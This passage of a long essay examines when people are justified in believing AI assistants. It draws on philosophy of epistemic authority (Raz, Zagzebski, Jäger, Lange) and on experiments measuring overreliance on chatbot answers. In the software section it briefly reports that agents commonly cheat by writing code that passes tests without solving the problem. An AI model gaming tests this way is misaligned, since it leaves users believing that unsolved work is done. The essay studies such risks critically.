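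Suppose an assistant is right 98% of the time, a check catches 80% of its errors, and an error would cost 500 dollars. Checking then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 500 = 8 dollars. For most people, that justifies a five-minute check but not one that takes a whole afternoon.

Checking can remain just as worthwhile when an assistant becomes more reliable, because people may also ask it more serious questions. At 99.9% reliability and a possible loss of 10,000 dollars, the result is again 8 dollars. A dangerous drug interaction could be far worse for the woman than losing 10,000 dollars, and reading the leaflet in the box would take her a minute or two, so she should have read it even if her assistant is excellent.

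How many errors a check catches matters as much as its price. Suppose she asks a second assistant, which is also right 98% of the time, and the two systems' errors have a correlation of 0.6. When the first is wrong, the second is also wrong about 61% of the time, so the check catches only about 39% of errors. In the 500-dollar case, it is worth about 4 dollars. Asking a second assistant costs almost nothing, so it may still be worthwhile, but it doesn't replace checking the leaflet.

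The formula leaves out two things. A check can mislead, for instance if an outdated leaflet makes her give up a medicine she could safely take, and the expected harm from such false alarms reduces the value of checking. But each check also adds to her record of the assistant's answers, which helps her decide about later ones.

### Relying on other people's reliability figures

To use the formula, the woman needs a value for *r*, and very few people have checked enough answers to work one out. Nearly everyone who knows that a model scores 68% on a factual test learned it from a company's website or a news report. This is testimony, so someone who requires independent reasons before believing an assistant seems to need reasons for believing the testers too, and then for believing whoever vouches for the testers. If she learned the figure by asking the assistant, her reason for believing it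 depends on already believing it.

Honest testers can also be wrong. They often use software to grade answers, because there are too many for people to read. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared human judgements of how faithful models' answers were with automatic measures of similarity. The differences between models were up to 28 times smaller on the automatic measures than in the human judgements. Two assistants could therefore score almost equally on an automatic test even when human judges would see a large difference between them.

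A model may also have seen the test questions in training, which could inflate its score. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its factual questions private and has compared scores on the private and public ones. Across 86 models, the average difference was only 0.2 points, which is good evidence that publication has not inflated the scores. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private. Secrecy protects a test from this problem, but it also prevents outsiders from reading the questions and judging whether they are fair, so readers have to rely more on the tester's word.

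The regress is less damaging than it looks, because the people at each stage have different interests and can correct each other. If a developer exaggerates its model's accuracy, as it has a motive to do, its rivals and many journalists have reason to expose it. Marchal and colleagues point out that human experts' credibility also depends on institutions such as peer review and penalties for dishonesty, and they want similar arrangements for AI systems. Among other things, they propose that the public help decide what error rate is unacceptable in medicine or law. For now, a user can give more weight to an accuracy figure if the tester is independent of the developer and has published its method, and if other testers have found something similar.

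She can also check a small sample of answers herself, which can reveal a serious problem but can't establish high reliability. If published tests suggest that an assistant is right 98% of the time on questions like hers, 20 correct answers in a row add little evidence, because an assistant that is right only 95% of the time would still have about a 36% chance of getting all 20 right. But four wrong answers out of 20 would be a strong reason to think the published figure doesn't apply to her questions.

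### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a person can sometimes believe an AI system's output without having a view on how reliable the system is. For example, a language model might prove a long-standing conjecture and write the proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check it.

A small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. It does not use the author's record, style or motives, so it would give the same result for a proof by a famous mathematician, a habitual liar or a language model. Magnus's methods for judging a source, and his reasons for thinking they fail for chatbots, do not apply to such a proof.

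People who rely on the result still need the kernel to be free of relevant errors, which is easier to ensure for a small program that many people have examined. They also need the theorem in the Lean file to be the conjecture that the model was supposed to prove. A flawed definition could turn a hard problem into an easy one, and the kernel would accept a valid proof of the easy one. Mathematicians therefore have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but these are usually much shorter than the proof, and mathematicians don't have to take the model's word for any step.

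Most people will neither run Lean nor understand the statement, so they believe the result on the testimony of people who have done both. Those people are ordinary human speakers, and anyone with the training and a suitable computer can repeat their work. A non-mathematician who believes them is relying, as Hardwig describes, on others who have good reasons of their own.

Software offers a partial parallel. If an assistant writes a program to sort a list, the user can run it on a hundred lists and check the results. But tests cover only some of the cases a program will meet, and a model can write code that passes them without solving the problem, which is a common way for agents to cheat. A formal proof that the program sorts every list correctly would rule out both problems, but only if "sorts correctly" is defined properly. If the definition requires only that the output be in order, a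 program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

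## How much weight an answer should carry against one's own judgement

Computers can prove the answers to very few questions. On the rest, a user can have good reasons to believe an assistant and some reason of her own to disagree. Suppose the assistant tells the woman with the two medicines that they do not interact, but she remembers that a friend felt dizzy after taking the same pair. She has to decide whether her friend's experience should still count.

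In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) retells a similar story from the philosopher Bocheński. As a trainee pilot, Bocheński calculated that on a long flight he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, told him that 5,500 feet was enough and that he should go a different way. Bocheński asked why, but the instructor just got into his plane and set off, and Bocheński followed him. Philosophers disagree about what Bocheński should have done with his own calculations once he heard the instructor's verdict.

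### Letting an authority's verdict replace one's own reasons

According to the preemption thesis, an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons instead of being added to them, so Bocheński should have stopped relying on his. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief in a 2012 book. In her view, a person should treat someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what that authority believes than by working the matter out herself. The authority's belief then becomes her reason, and she no longer rests her belief on her other reasons, though she doesn't have to forget them.

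Zagzebski's authorities need not be people. In a review of her book *Epistemic Authority*, Baril notes that thermometers and GPS systems qualify. Zagzebski also requires that a person's reason for following an authority not depend on what the authority believes. A driver who turns left because her GPS directs her left would have had the same sort of reason to turn right if it had directed her right.

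The main argument for preemption is about track records. An authority is by definition right more often than the layperson on the questions at issue. Raz argues that if the layperson always adopts the authority's verdict, her error rate falls to the authority's, and that she can achieve this only by letting the verdict preempt her own judgement altogether. Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, puts the argument in terms of confidence. If an authority is 78% confident of something, a layperson who leans the other way and mixes in her own reasons will end up less than 78% confident. Since the authority is better at judging how confident to be, this probably makes her estimate worse.

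In a paper also called *Epistemic Authority*, the philosophers Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a limited version of the thesis on different grounds. They argue that an authority's belief typically gives a layperson reason to think that someone has evaluated her evidence better than she did. This is a defeater for her reasoning, so she should stop relying on that evidence directly. For example, if an accountant adds up a customer's receipts and gets a different total, the customer's own sum is no longer much reason to believe her total. The argument is persuasive when the authority has seen all of the layperson's evidence.

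Arnon Keren argues that someone who tells us something invites us to trust her, and that trusting involves lowering one's guard. A hearer who still weighs her own reasons is taking precautions against the speaker's mistakes, so she hasn't fully accepted the invitation. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, and that a hearer can only partly lower her guard and still trust. Even if Keren is right about what full trust involves, it may not be reasonable to trust a particular speaker that much.

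### The total evidence view

On the total evidence view, an authority's verdict is one reason to weigh with all the others, though it may be by far the weightiest. Jäger, Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy reject preemption as a general rule. Lackey thinks people should never believe preemptively, while Jäger and Dormandy accept that it can be appropriate, for instance when a layperson is completely clueless and knows that the authority is highly reliable.

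One of their complaints is that preemption makes deference uncritical. Human authorities overlook things, and Bocheński's instructor may never have considered the reasons behind the plan he dismissed. Constantin and Grundmann discuss an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. A layperson looks up at a clear sky and can't see it. They agree that she may take her own observation into account, but say that the question has left the astronomer's domain, because she now has a method at least as good as his. Jäger finds this odd, because if she does see the comet, she has used the same method, so the astronomer loses his authority over the question just as she confirms his prediction.

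Lackey worries about people whose communities have taught them to trust the wrong authorities. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that their leaders are her best guide to the truth. If she lets the leaders' verdicts replace her own reasons, she gives up whatever might have led her to doubt them. Jäger points out that if an authority must actually be in a better position to know, these leaders aren't authorities. This defends the definition but doesn't help the follower, who can't tell that her leaders don't meet it.

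Preemption can also deprive a person of a good basis for her belief. If her own reasons are sound, she seems worse off when she stops resting her belief on them, and Jäger doubts that people can do this while they still regard the reasons as good. The loss is clearest when she and the authority already agree. Dormandy argues that an authority's belief together with an independent reason makes a claim more probable than the authority's belief alone. A person who drops her own reason therefore has weaker support for a claim she was right about. As Popowicz explains, Zagzebski accepts this kind of loss. She thinks people should prefer the most accurate beliefs to beliefs that reflect all their evidence if they can't have both.

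### When the assistant and the user disagree

Whether people must choose between the two depends on how they do the weighing. Suppose that on a certain kind of yes-or-no question an assistant is right 95% of the time and a user 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The four possible outcomes then have these probabilities:

| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant right** | 66.5% | 28.5% |
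| **Assistant wrong** | 3.5% | 1.5% |

The user and the assistant disagree on 32% of questions, and the assistant is right in about 89% of those cases. They agree on the other 68%, where they are right about 98% of the time.

The track-record argument is therefore right that the user should follow the assistant when they disagree. If she overruled it in one disagreement out of five, chosen at random, her accuracy would fall from 95% to 90%. But she can still use her own view to decide how confident to be, which is 89% when they disagree and 98% when they agree. If she discarded her view, she would be 95% confident in both cases. A user who weighs both views correctly gives the same answers as one who preempts, so Raz is wrong that only preemption can bring her accuracy up to the authority's. She also has a better idea of which answers to check. If a check catches 80% of errors and a mistake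 would cost $500, checking is worth about $44 after a disagreement and about $9 after an agreement.

The user's view can also change the verdict when there is a third source. Suppose a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time disagrees with the assistant, and her errors are independent too. Based on those two alone, the assistant is still right in about 68% of such cases. If the user independently reached the pharmacist's conclusion, the figure falls to 47.5%. A user who had set aside her own view would follow the assistant and be wrong slightly more often than right.

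Real users' errors are rarely independent of an assistant's, because both may have learned from the same web pages. If the user is still right 70% of the time overall but wrong on 72% of the questions that the assistant gets wrong, the assistant has a 95% chance of being right whether or not they agree. Her view then adds nothing, and preemption is exactly right. If their errors overlapped any more, the assistant would be more likely to be right when they disagreed than when they agreed. Her opinion also adds little if she forms it after reading the assistant's answer.

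### A fact the assistant does not have

The result is different if the user knows something relevant that the assistant doesn't. Suppose the woman is allergic to an ingredient in the cough medicine and never mentioned it. The assistant may be right that the two medicines don't interact, but that isn't enough to show that she can safely take both.

Suppose one in every hundred people who ask this question has the allergy but doesn't mention it, and the assistant tells all hundred that they can take both. It can still be right 95% of the time if it is right for about 96% of the other ninety-nine. The 95% figure is accurate for the whole group, but the assistant is wrong for everyone in it who has her allergy. She should reject its answer, even though her general judgement about medicines is much worse than the assistant's.

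Constantin and Grundmann's argument for preemption doesn't apply to evidence that the assistant never received, since the assistant can't have evaluated it. Popowicz contrasts a patient consulting a doctor with a non-physicist asking the physicist Peter Higgs about subatomic particles. The non-physicist probably has no relevant evidence, while the patient has symptoms and experiences that the doctor can learn about only from her.

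The woman's best response is usually to mention the allergy and ask again. Once the assistant has that evidence, she has more reason to defer to it. Her friend's dizziness, however, is unlikely to add much, because the assistant's answer already reflects what has been written about the side effects of common medicines in a great many people.

### Artificial epistemic authorities

Rico Hauswald argues that AI systems can be epistemic authorities in the full sense. As Bell explains, Hauswald observes that people already defer to things that don't testify or hold beliefs. He therefore counts something as an authority if facts about it indicate the truth of a claim strongly enough that a person should believe the claim. Bell objects that a tree's rings would then be an authority on the tree's age, which reduces authority to reliability. This is a reasonable complaint about the word "authority",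 but a person who wants to know the tree's age should believe the rings whatever she calls them. Zagzebski was already willing to count thermometers as authorities.

Someone can call an AI system an authority without accepting preemption. Hauswald himself rejects it. In *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* he also criticises qualified versions, some of them because they can't explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority.

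Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers what users should do if some AI systems are "artificial epistemic authorities". Preemption looks especially attractive with such systems because they don't get tired and, in some narrow fields, make fewer mistakes than human experts. But Lange thinks the standard objections also become stronger. Because a system has a good record, users may assume it has already taken their reasons into account. AI systems can also influence what people see and read, which makes it harder for people to notice when they have come to rely on a bad source. And a doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis loses one basis for her belief without gaining another she can understand.

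Some of this description is out of date. Lange writes that artificial authorities show no hesitation, self-doubt or accessible reasoning. Some current models often decline to answer, and many assistants display reasoning, though it is an imperfect guide to how they reached an answer. Lange also cites the *AI Index Report 2024* for the claim that AI struggles with complex reasoning and competition-level mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been unsolved since 1991. Opacity is less of a worry when an assistant can give reasons that a user is able to check. But users may now be more likely to think a system infallible, because they have fewer chances to catch a better system in a mistake.

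### Expert or instrument

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) deny that AI systems can be experts, however accurate their predictions. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the intellectual abilities and character of the knower. In their view, expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems do not show. But they think a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. A pharmacist who works with an AI system might qualify. It is harder to see how the woman could, since she has no understanding of pharmacology to contribute.

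Other definitions of expertise are easier for AI to meet. In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Croce identifies experts by their ability to advance their discipline rather than to inform laypeople. By that test alone, a model that proves a long-standing conjecture has a good claim to be an expert in mathematics. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine could reply that the model made the advance without understanding it. Assessing this reply would require a test of understanding that goes beyond proving, explaining and applying results, and it isn't clear what that test would be.

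An AI system could be an authority for someone without being an expert. Jäger repeats Croce's example of a grandmother who is an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe, though she knows little about fish by adult standards. According to a summary from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine also grant AI systems, including large language models, a weak form of authority in certain contexts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, say that comparing AI with human experts is meant only to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust. They add that the same system might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, gives this some support by pointing out that a learning instrument's behaviour depends on its training data as well as its design and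 calibration, and that it makes inferences scientists used to make themselves.

The track-record argument depends only on a difference in reliability, so the woman can decide how much weight to give the assistant's answer without settling whether it is an expert. That question matters more if she wants to understand why two medicines interact. Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) describes a "Socratic authority" who helps people see how strong their reasons are, and who may not know the answer either. Preemption is a poor model for this kind of help, because teachers usually want pupils to see where their own reasoning went wrong. An assistant could give a user this help by going through her reasons with her, whether or not it understands them.

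### Lange's four conditions

Lange proposes that users defer by default to an AI system that they have good grounds to recognise as an authority. They should withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- **Signs of unreliability:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
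- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The unmentioned allergy is an example of novel evidence, and a report that the assistant confuses similar drug names would be a sign of unreliability. Domain mismatch is easier to judge for a system that reads chest X-rays, whose makers can say what they tested it on, than for a general assistant, which has no fixed domain. Lange accepts that few current systems easily meet his standard for an authority, but thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

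Lange presents his rule as a total evidence view, on which the system's output is one reason among others. But under the rule, users should defer whenever none of the four conditions holds, so they may never weigh their own ordinary opinions. In the worked example, the rule gives the user the right answers but doesn't distinguish those that are 89% likely to be true from those that are 98% likely. The rule is close to the form of preemption that Hexsel defends in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, on which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

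### Whether an unskilled user can notice the conditions

A user can apply Lange's rule only if she can tell when one of its conditions holds. A conflict between authorities is the easiest to notice. If a pharmacist tells the woman not to combine the medicines, she can see without knowing pharmacology that the pharmacist and the assistant disagree, though she has to ask the pharmacist first. Watson (2025) argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to judge disagreements between experts. Lange's rule is less demanding, because she only has to stop deferring and can hold off on the cough medicine until she learns more. She must still judge whether the pharmacist is about as reliable as the assistant.

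Laypeople can also recognise some bad advice. Zagzebski imagines a doctor, sensible until now, who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. Grundmann suggests that laypeople can look for disagreement from other authorities, mistakes in logic, and consequences known to be false in another field. He argues in *Preemptive Authority* that these checks let laypeople reject some outrageous judgements but not all, and that some outrageous judgements are true. The checks would help the woman very little, because the answer she received is not outrageous.

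With novel evidence, the user may have the relevant fact without realising it. The woman may remember that a painkiller once gave her a rash, but not know that her cough medicine contains the same drug. A good pharmacist would ask about allergies, and an assistant could too, so she wouldn't have to make the connection herself. Lange wants AI systems to give users the means to detect such problems. Marchal and colleagues want AI agents to be falsifiable as well as competent, and technical infrastructure that helps people trace and verify what they are told.

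A user who is too suspicious will also make mistakes. Suppose she overrules a 95% reliable assistant on yes-or-no questions whenever she doubts its answer. This improves her accuracy only if she is more than 19 times as likely to doubt a wrong answer as a right one. If she doubts 60% of the wrong answers, she must doubt fewer than about 3% of the right ones. The user in the worked example, who has only her general judgement, doubts 70% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones, so she is only about 2.3 times as likely to doubt a wrong answer. She can still use her doubts to decide what to check, since a false alarm then wastes only the time she spends checking.

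Lange expects his rule to protect the skills of doctors and other experts, because they have to stay alert for reasons to override the system. He gives no evidence that this would be enough. A radiologist who accepts nearly every AI reading gets some practice at looking for exceptions, but does much less of the ordinary reading from which radiologists learn to recognize them. If her skill declines as a result, she will find the rule's conditions harder to apply the longer she follows it.

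## How people decide whether to believe AI answers

Lange's rule helps only users who can tell when an assistant is likely to be wrong. Psychologists test this ability by showing people AI answers, some or all wrong, and recording which ones they accept. If people's trust follows accuracy, they should accept right answers much more often than wrong ones. Most of these experiments find some overreliance, which means accepting a source's answers more often than its accuracy warrants. Some people make the opposite mistake and reject good advice.

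### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions so that the AI would get them wrong, and their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always did. Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 often answered correctly, so the experiments don't measure how accurate assistants are in general.

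In one experiment, 310 people answered questions either alone or with the option of seeing an AI answer to each one. Those answering alone withheld an answer 44% of the time, by leaving a blank, typing at random or saying they didn't know, compared with 3% of the time for those with the option. An earlier version with a live model gave a similar result, 36% against 6%.

The other three experiments also measured accuracy. Among participants with no money at stake, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and those with AI answered 9.2% correctly. In one of these experiments, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

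The 9.2% is about what copying the advice would produce. The advice in these three experiments came from 18 recorded answers, three for each question. One matched an answer the researchers accepted (that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green) and another was partly right, so someone who copied every answer would have scored between about 6% and 11%.

Participants who gave fewer "I don't know" answers may have been delegating sensibly, even though the advice was usually wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the wrong advice rules this out, but whether delegating is sensible depends on what participants had reason to expect, and nobody had told them that the AI would fail these questions. Someone whose own assistant is usually right about films has some reason to believe this one. The comparison group also received no advice at all. A third group that received the same wrong answers from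 a stranger or a web page would have shown how much of the effect was due to AI.

But people with AI also got fewer questions right than people with no help. The researchers point out that some of the people with AI must have given up answers they knew or could have reached. People take this risk whenever they let an authority's verdict replace their own reasons, and these participants took it with a source they had never tested.

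Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer, so they could expect to gain from answering only if their chance of being right was above 50%. When the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, as a summary does above search results, paid participants declined 7% of the time, compared with 39% for those without AI. On these averages, a person with AI would lose about 39 cents over the six questions, and a person without it would lose about 4 cents.

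Money still had some effect. In that experiment, it raised the share of right answers among people with AI from 7% to 14%. In the two experiments where people could choose whether to see advice, those with money at stake asked for it less often. The researchers predicted that having AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but the results didn't support this. The stakes were tiny, so the experiments can't show what people would do when a mistake could hurt them.

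### Following right and wrong answers

Nearly all the advice on the film questions was bad, so they can't show whether people tell good advice from bad. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied the quality of the advice, using seven questions that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

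In the first experiment, 121 people in a laboratory worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time. Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions. They followed 92.7% of the right answers they saw and 79.8% of the wrong ones. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for those who worked alone, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

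A third experiment, with 450 people online, added payment and feedback for some participants, who earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The table shows the share of questions that people answered correctly in the two experiments, including those for which they could have consulted the chatbot but didn't.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
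|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

With payment and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% without. They also followed more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Because the same people received both payment and feedback, we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped. Feedback is harder to arrange than payment outside a laboratory. The woman with the two medicines may feel fine after taking a risky combination, or feel ill for some other reason, so she would learn little about whether the answer she received was right.

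In the second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit made participants less accurate overall, but they followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 79.8% figure probably overstates it. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of unaided, so some participants who "followed" it would have given them anyway. A final answer also doesn't show how much thought went into it. But people did worse with a wrong chatbot than with none. Their accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points in the first experiment, so some must have replaced a right answer, or one they would have reached, with a wrong one.

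These rates show how little a user's own judgement may add to an assistant's reliability. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time, and a user follows right and wrong answers as often as participants did in the first experiment. By Bayes' theorem, the share of the answers she accepts that are true is

(0.95 × 0.927) / (0.95 × 0.927 + 0.05 × 0.798) ≈ 95.7%.

Her scrutiny has raised the figure by less than one percentage point. With the rates from the group that received payment and feedback, the figure rises to 96.8%. The true gain could be smaller, because someone who rarely sees an error may be less alert than people whose chatbot was wrong half the time. It could also be larger on subjects she knows well.

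### Manner, length and displayed reasoning

If people have trouble judging the content of an answer, they may rely on how it sounds. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested this with 477 people, who each asked one question of what they believed was a new health assistant and received misinformation. Those who got a more conversational version found the information more credible. One of the false claims was that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). According to the researchers, a conversational manner suppresses the usual assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements.

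The experiment also varied whether people could verify the answer. Some saw only an icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a verification button before going on, some could click one if they chose, and the rest had no such option. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, which suggests that the warnings assistants commonly carry may not be enough to lower it. But people who click an optional button may be more sceptical to begin with. Every answer was also false, so the experiment can't show whether a verification button makes people trust true answers more or just makes them trust all answers less.

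*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) included true answers as well as false ones. Its 199 participants were given six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly. About half the participants had a neutral chatbot, and the rest had a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version, after adjusting for factors such as trust and familiarity with the topic. This result is fragile, because it only just reached statistical significance and warmth had no clear effect on how many questions people got right.

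People also judge an answer by its length and by how much uncertainty it expresses. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) describes a "calibration gap" between a model's confidence in an answer, measured by the probability it assigns, and people's confidence in that answer after reading the model's explanation. People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The gap narrowed when the wording of the explanation reflected the model's confidence. Stated uncertainty can therefore help users tell weak answers from strong ones, but not if the assistant hedges every sentence.

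Seeing an AI's reasoning could in principle help a user find a mistake. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge (2025)*, participants made decisions with advice from an AI system. In one phase, they had a relevant fact that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a brief version and 81.7% when they saw a long one. In the phase without the extra fact, baseline agreement was 88.7%. Participants did use what they knew, but seeing the AI's reasoning undid about a third of the difference. The reasoning made them less careful, even though its omission of a crucial fact should have made them more so.

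Hesitation in an AI's displayed reasoning may affect trust differently. *ReTrace (2025)*, a small study of ways to visualise reasoning, reports that repeated self-checks made some participants doubt the answer more. Most of the others said following the reasoning made them more confident. The questions were easy, with about nine in ten answers correct, so the study can't show whether either reaction helped people catch errors.

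Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) explain such effects in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, though they ran no experiment of their own. They argue that displayed reasoning makes a system look like something that thinks, and so like something that could do a person's thinking for her. This alone doesn't make people defer, since most of us wouldn't let just anyone who can think calculate a drug dosage. People defer when they also believe that the system knows more or judges better than they do. Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for their reasons. The evidence doesn't support so strong a rule, because a four-percentage-point rise in agreement is a modest harm and users can check some displayed reasoning for themselves.

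### How often people check

When surveys ask people whether they check AI answers, people may misremember or want to seem careful. Yazan and colleagues instead used a browser extension to log the pages participants opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened pages other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Those who trusted chatbots more checked less. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no measurable effect on whether participants checked it.

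This experiment probably overstates how much people check chatbot answers in ordinary life, because a search button sat next to the chatbot and participants knew that the extension was recording them. Participants who consulted more AI sources were more accurate, but those who opened more non-AI pages were not. This may be because the researchers took the wrong answer options from common misleading search results, so a web search could easily turn up a page that repeated the chatbot's mistake.

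In Liao and Sundar's experiment, nearly half of the participants who could verify the answer did so. They had a button in front of them and believed they were helping to test a new product. By contrast, Lack and colleagues cite a figure of less than 1% for people who click a link in Google's AI summaries to verify them. People who don't click aren't necessarily careless, because many searches are for trivial things, such as an actor's age, and readers can also check a summary by scrolling down to the ordinary results.

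Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied English-language conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to give to researchers. They found 368,644 cases in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer. A language model sorted the replies, and a human reviewer who looked at samples of those labelled as checks or challenges agreed with about nine in ten.

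The 28.7% figure could overestimate or underestimate checking. A user who writes "Are you sure?" counts as checking, but she has only asked the same system again. The records don't show whether anyone clicked a source or looked elsewhere. They also leave out people who read an answer and closed the window, as the woman did before taking her medicines.

In these conversations, 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address, so users seldom had a link to follow. Some links may not have survived in the records, and current assistants that search the web probably do better than the ones in these conversations, which date from 2023 to 2025. But an answer that mentions "studies" without naming one gives users the impression of evidence without letting them examine it.

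### Rejecting good advice

Before AI assistants, research on advice mostly found that people relied on others too little. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, although averaging the two estimates would be more accurate. Their own participants relied on advice too much, perhaps because they were asked about the colour of a cartoon turtle and few had a firm opinion about it. Someone who has already made an estimate has a view of her own to weigh against the advice.

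People can underuse artificial advisers as well. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people worked with seven "artificial advisers". The researchers call people's use of advice "adaptive yet suboptimal", meaning that it responded to circumstances but people gained less than they could have. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer even when it was right. Their caution depended on a poor guess about which questions chatbots can answer.

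In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people a language model's verdicts on political headlines. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, yet its verdicts didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Participants may have underused good advice, but the 90% figure covers only false headlines. If the model also cast doubt on many true ones, people had little reason to follow it.

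Trust did not closely match accuracy in any of these experiments, though the two were related in several. In Yazan and colleagues' study, after similar adjustments, the odds that participants agreed with the chatbot were about three times as high when it was right as when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who used ChatGPT to choose between options visited fewer websites than people who used Google, and did no worse. Checking less can be reasonable when an assistant is good enough for the task.

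Participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. A person who applies the same level of trust to every answer will do well only if that level happens to suit the chatbot's accuracy.

### Whether users meet Fricker's requirement

Fricker would require users to monitor the AI system for signs of incompetence. Many participants in these experiments seem not to have done so, since they checked either every answer or none and accepted most wrong answers to questions they could have worked out. If ordinary users behave the same way, few of them meet her requirement.

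Accepting a wrong answer doesn't by itself show that a person failed to monitor. Someone who hasn't seen *Momo* can read "the turtle is grey" attentively and find nothing wrong with it. Shaw and Nave's questions are a better test because participants could find the mistake in the answers. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, instead of the $1.10 given in the problem. A person who accepts a chatbot's answer of 10 cents has missed a sign of incompetence that a few seconds of arithmetic would have revealed.

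If Fricker is right, many users aren't justified in what they believe on an assistant's word, including much that is true. This doesn't show that her requirement is mistaken, because she is describing what justified belief takes, not predicting that most people have it. Similarly, if a survey found that most drivers change lanes without looking, careful driving would still involve looking.

A critic could base an objection on the experiments by adding a premise. The critic might say that most users are obviously justified, so any theory that denies it must be false. Philosophers argue this way about three-year-olds who believe their parents, and the argument is persuasive there, but it is much less persuasive for an adult who has just accepted that the ball costs 10 cents. The critic might instead say that people can't monitor an AI system, and that a requirement nobody can meet is pointless.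 But participants who received payment and feedback rejected wrong answers about twice as often, and Marcoccia and colleagues conclude from their results that AI changes people's willingness to use their judgement, not their capacity for it.

This reply has limits, since even the participants who received payment and feedback accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and effort cannot reveal a mistake that leaves no trace in the text. Fricker can still say that a user who cannot assess a source should suspend judgement. Anyone can do that, and participants without AI did so on up to 44% of the film questions, but people with AI almost stopped doing it.

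Some of these users would be unjustified even on a less demanding theory. Goldberg and Henderson's version of the default still requires alertness to defeaters, so the person who misses an obvious mistake about the ball fails their test too. But if someone's assistant is right 95% of the time, then at the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, about 96% of the answers she accepts are true. A reliabilist may therefore consider her justified, even though her own scrutiny contributes almost nothing to that figure.

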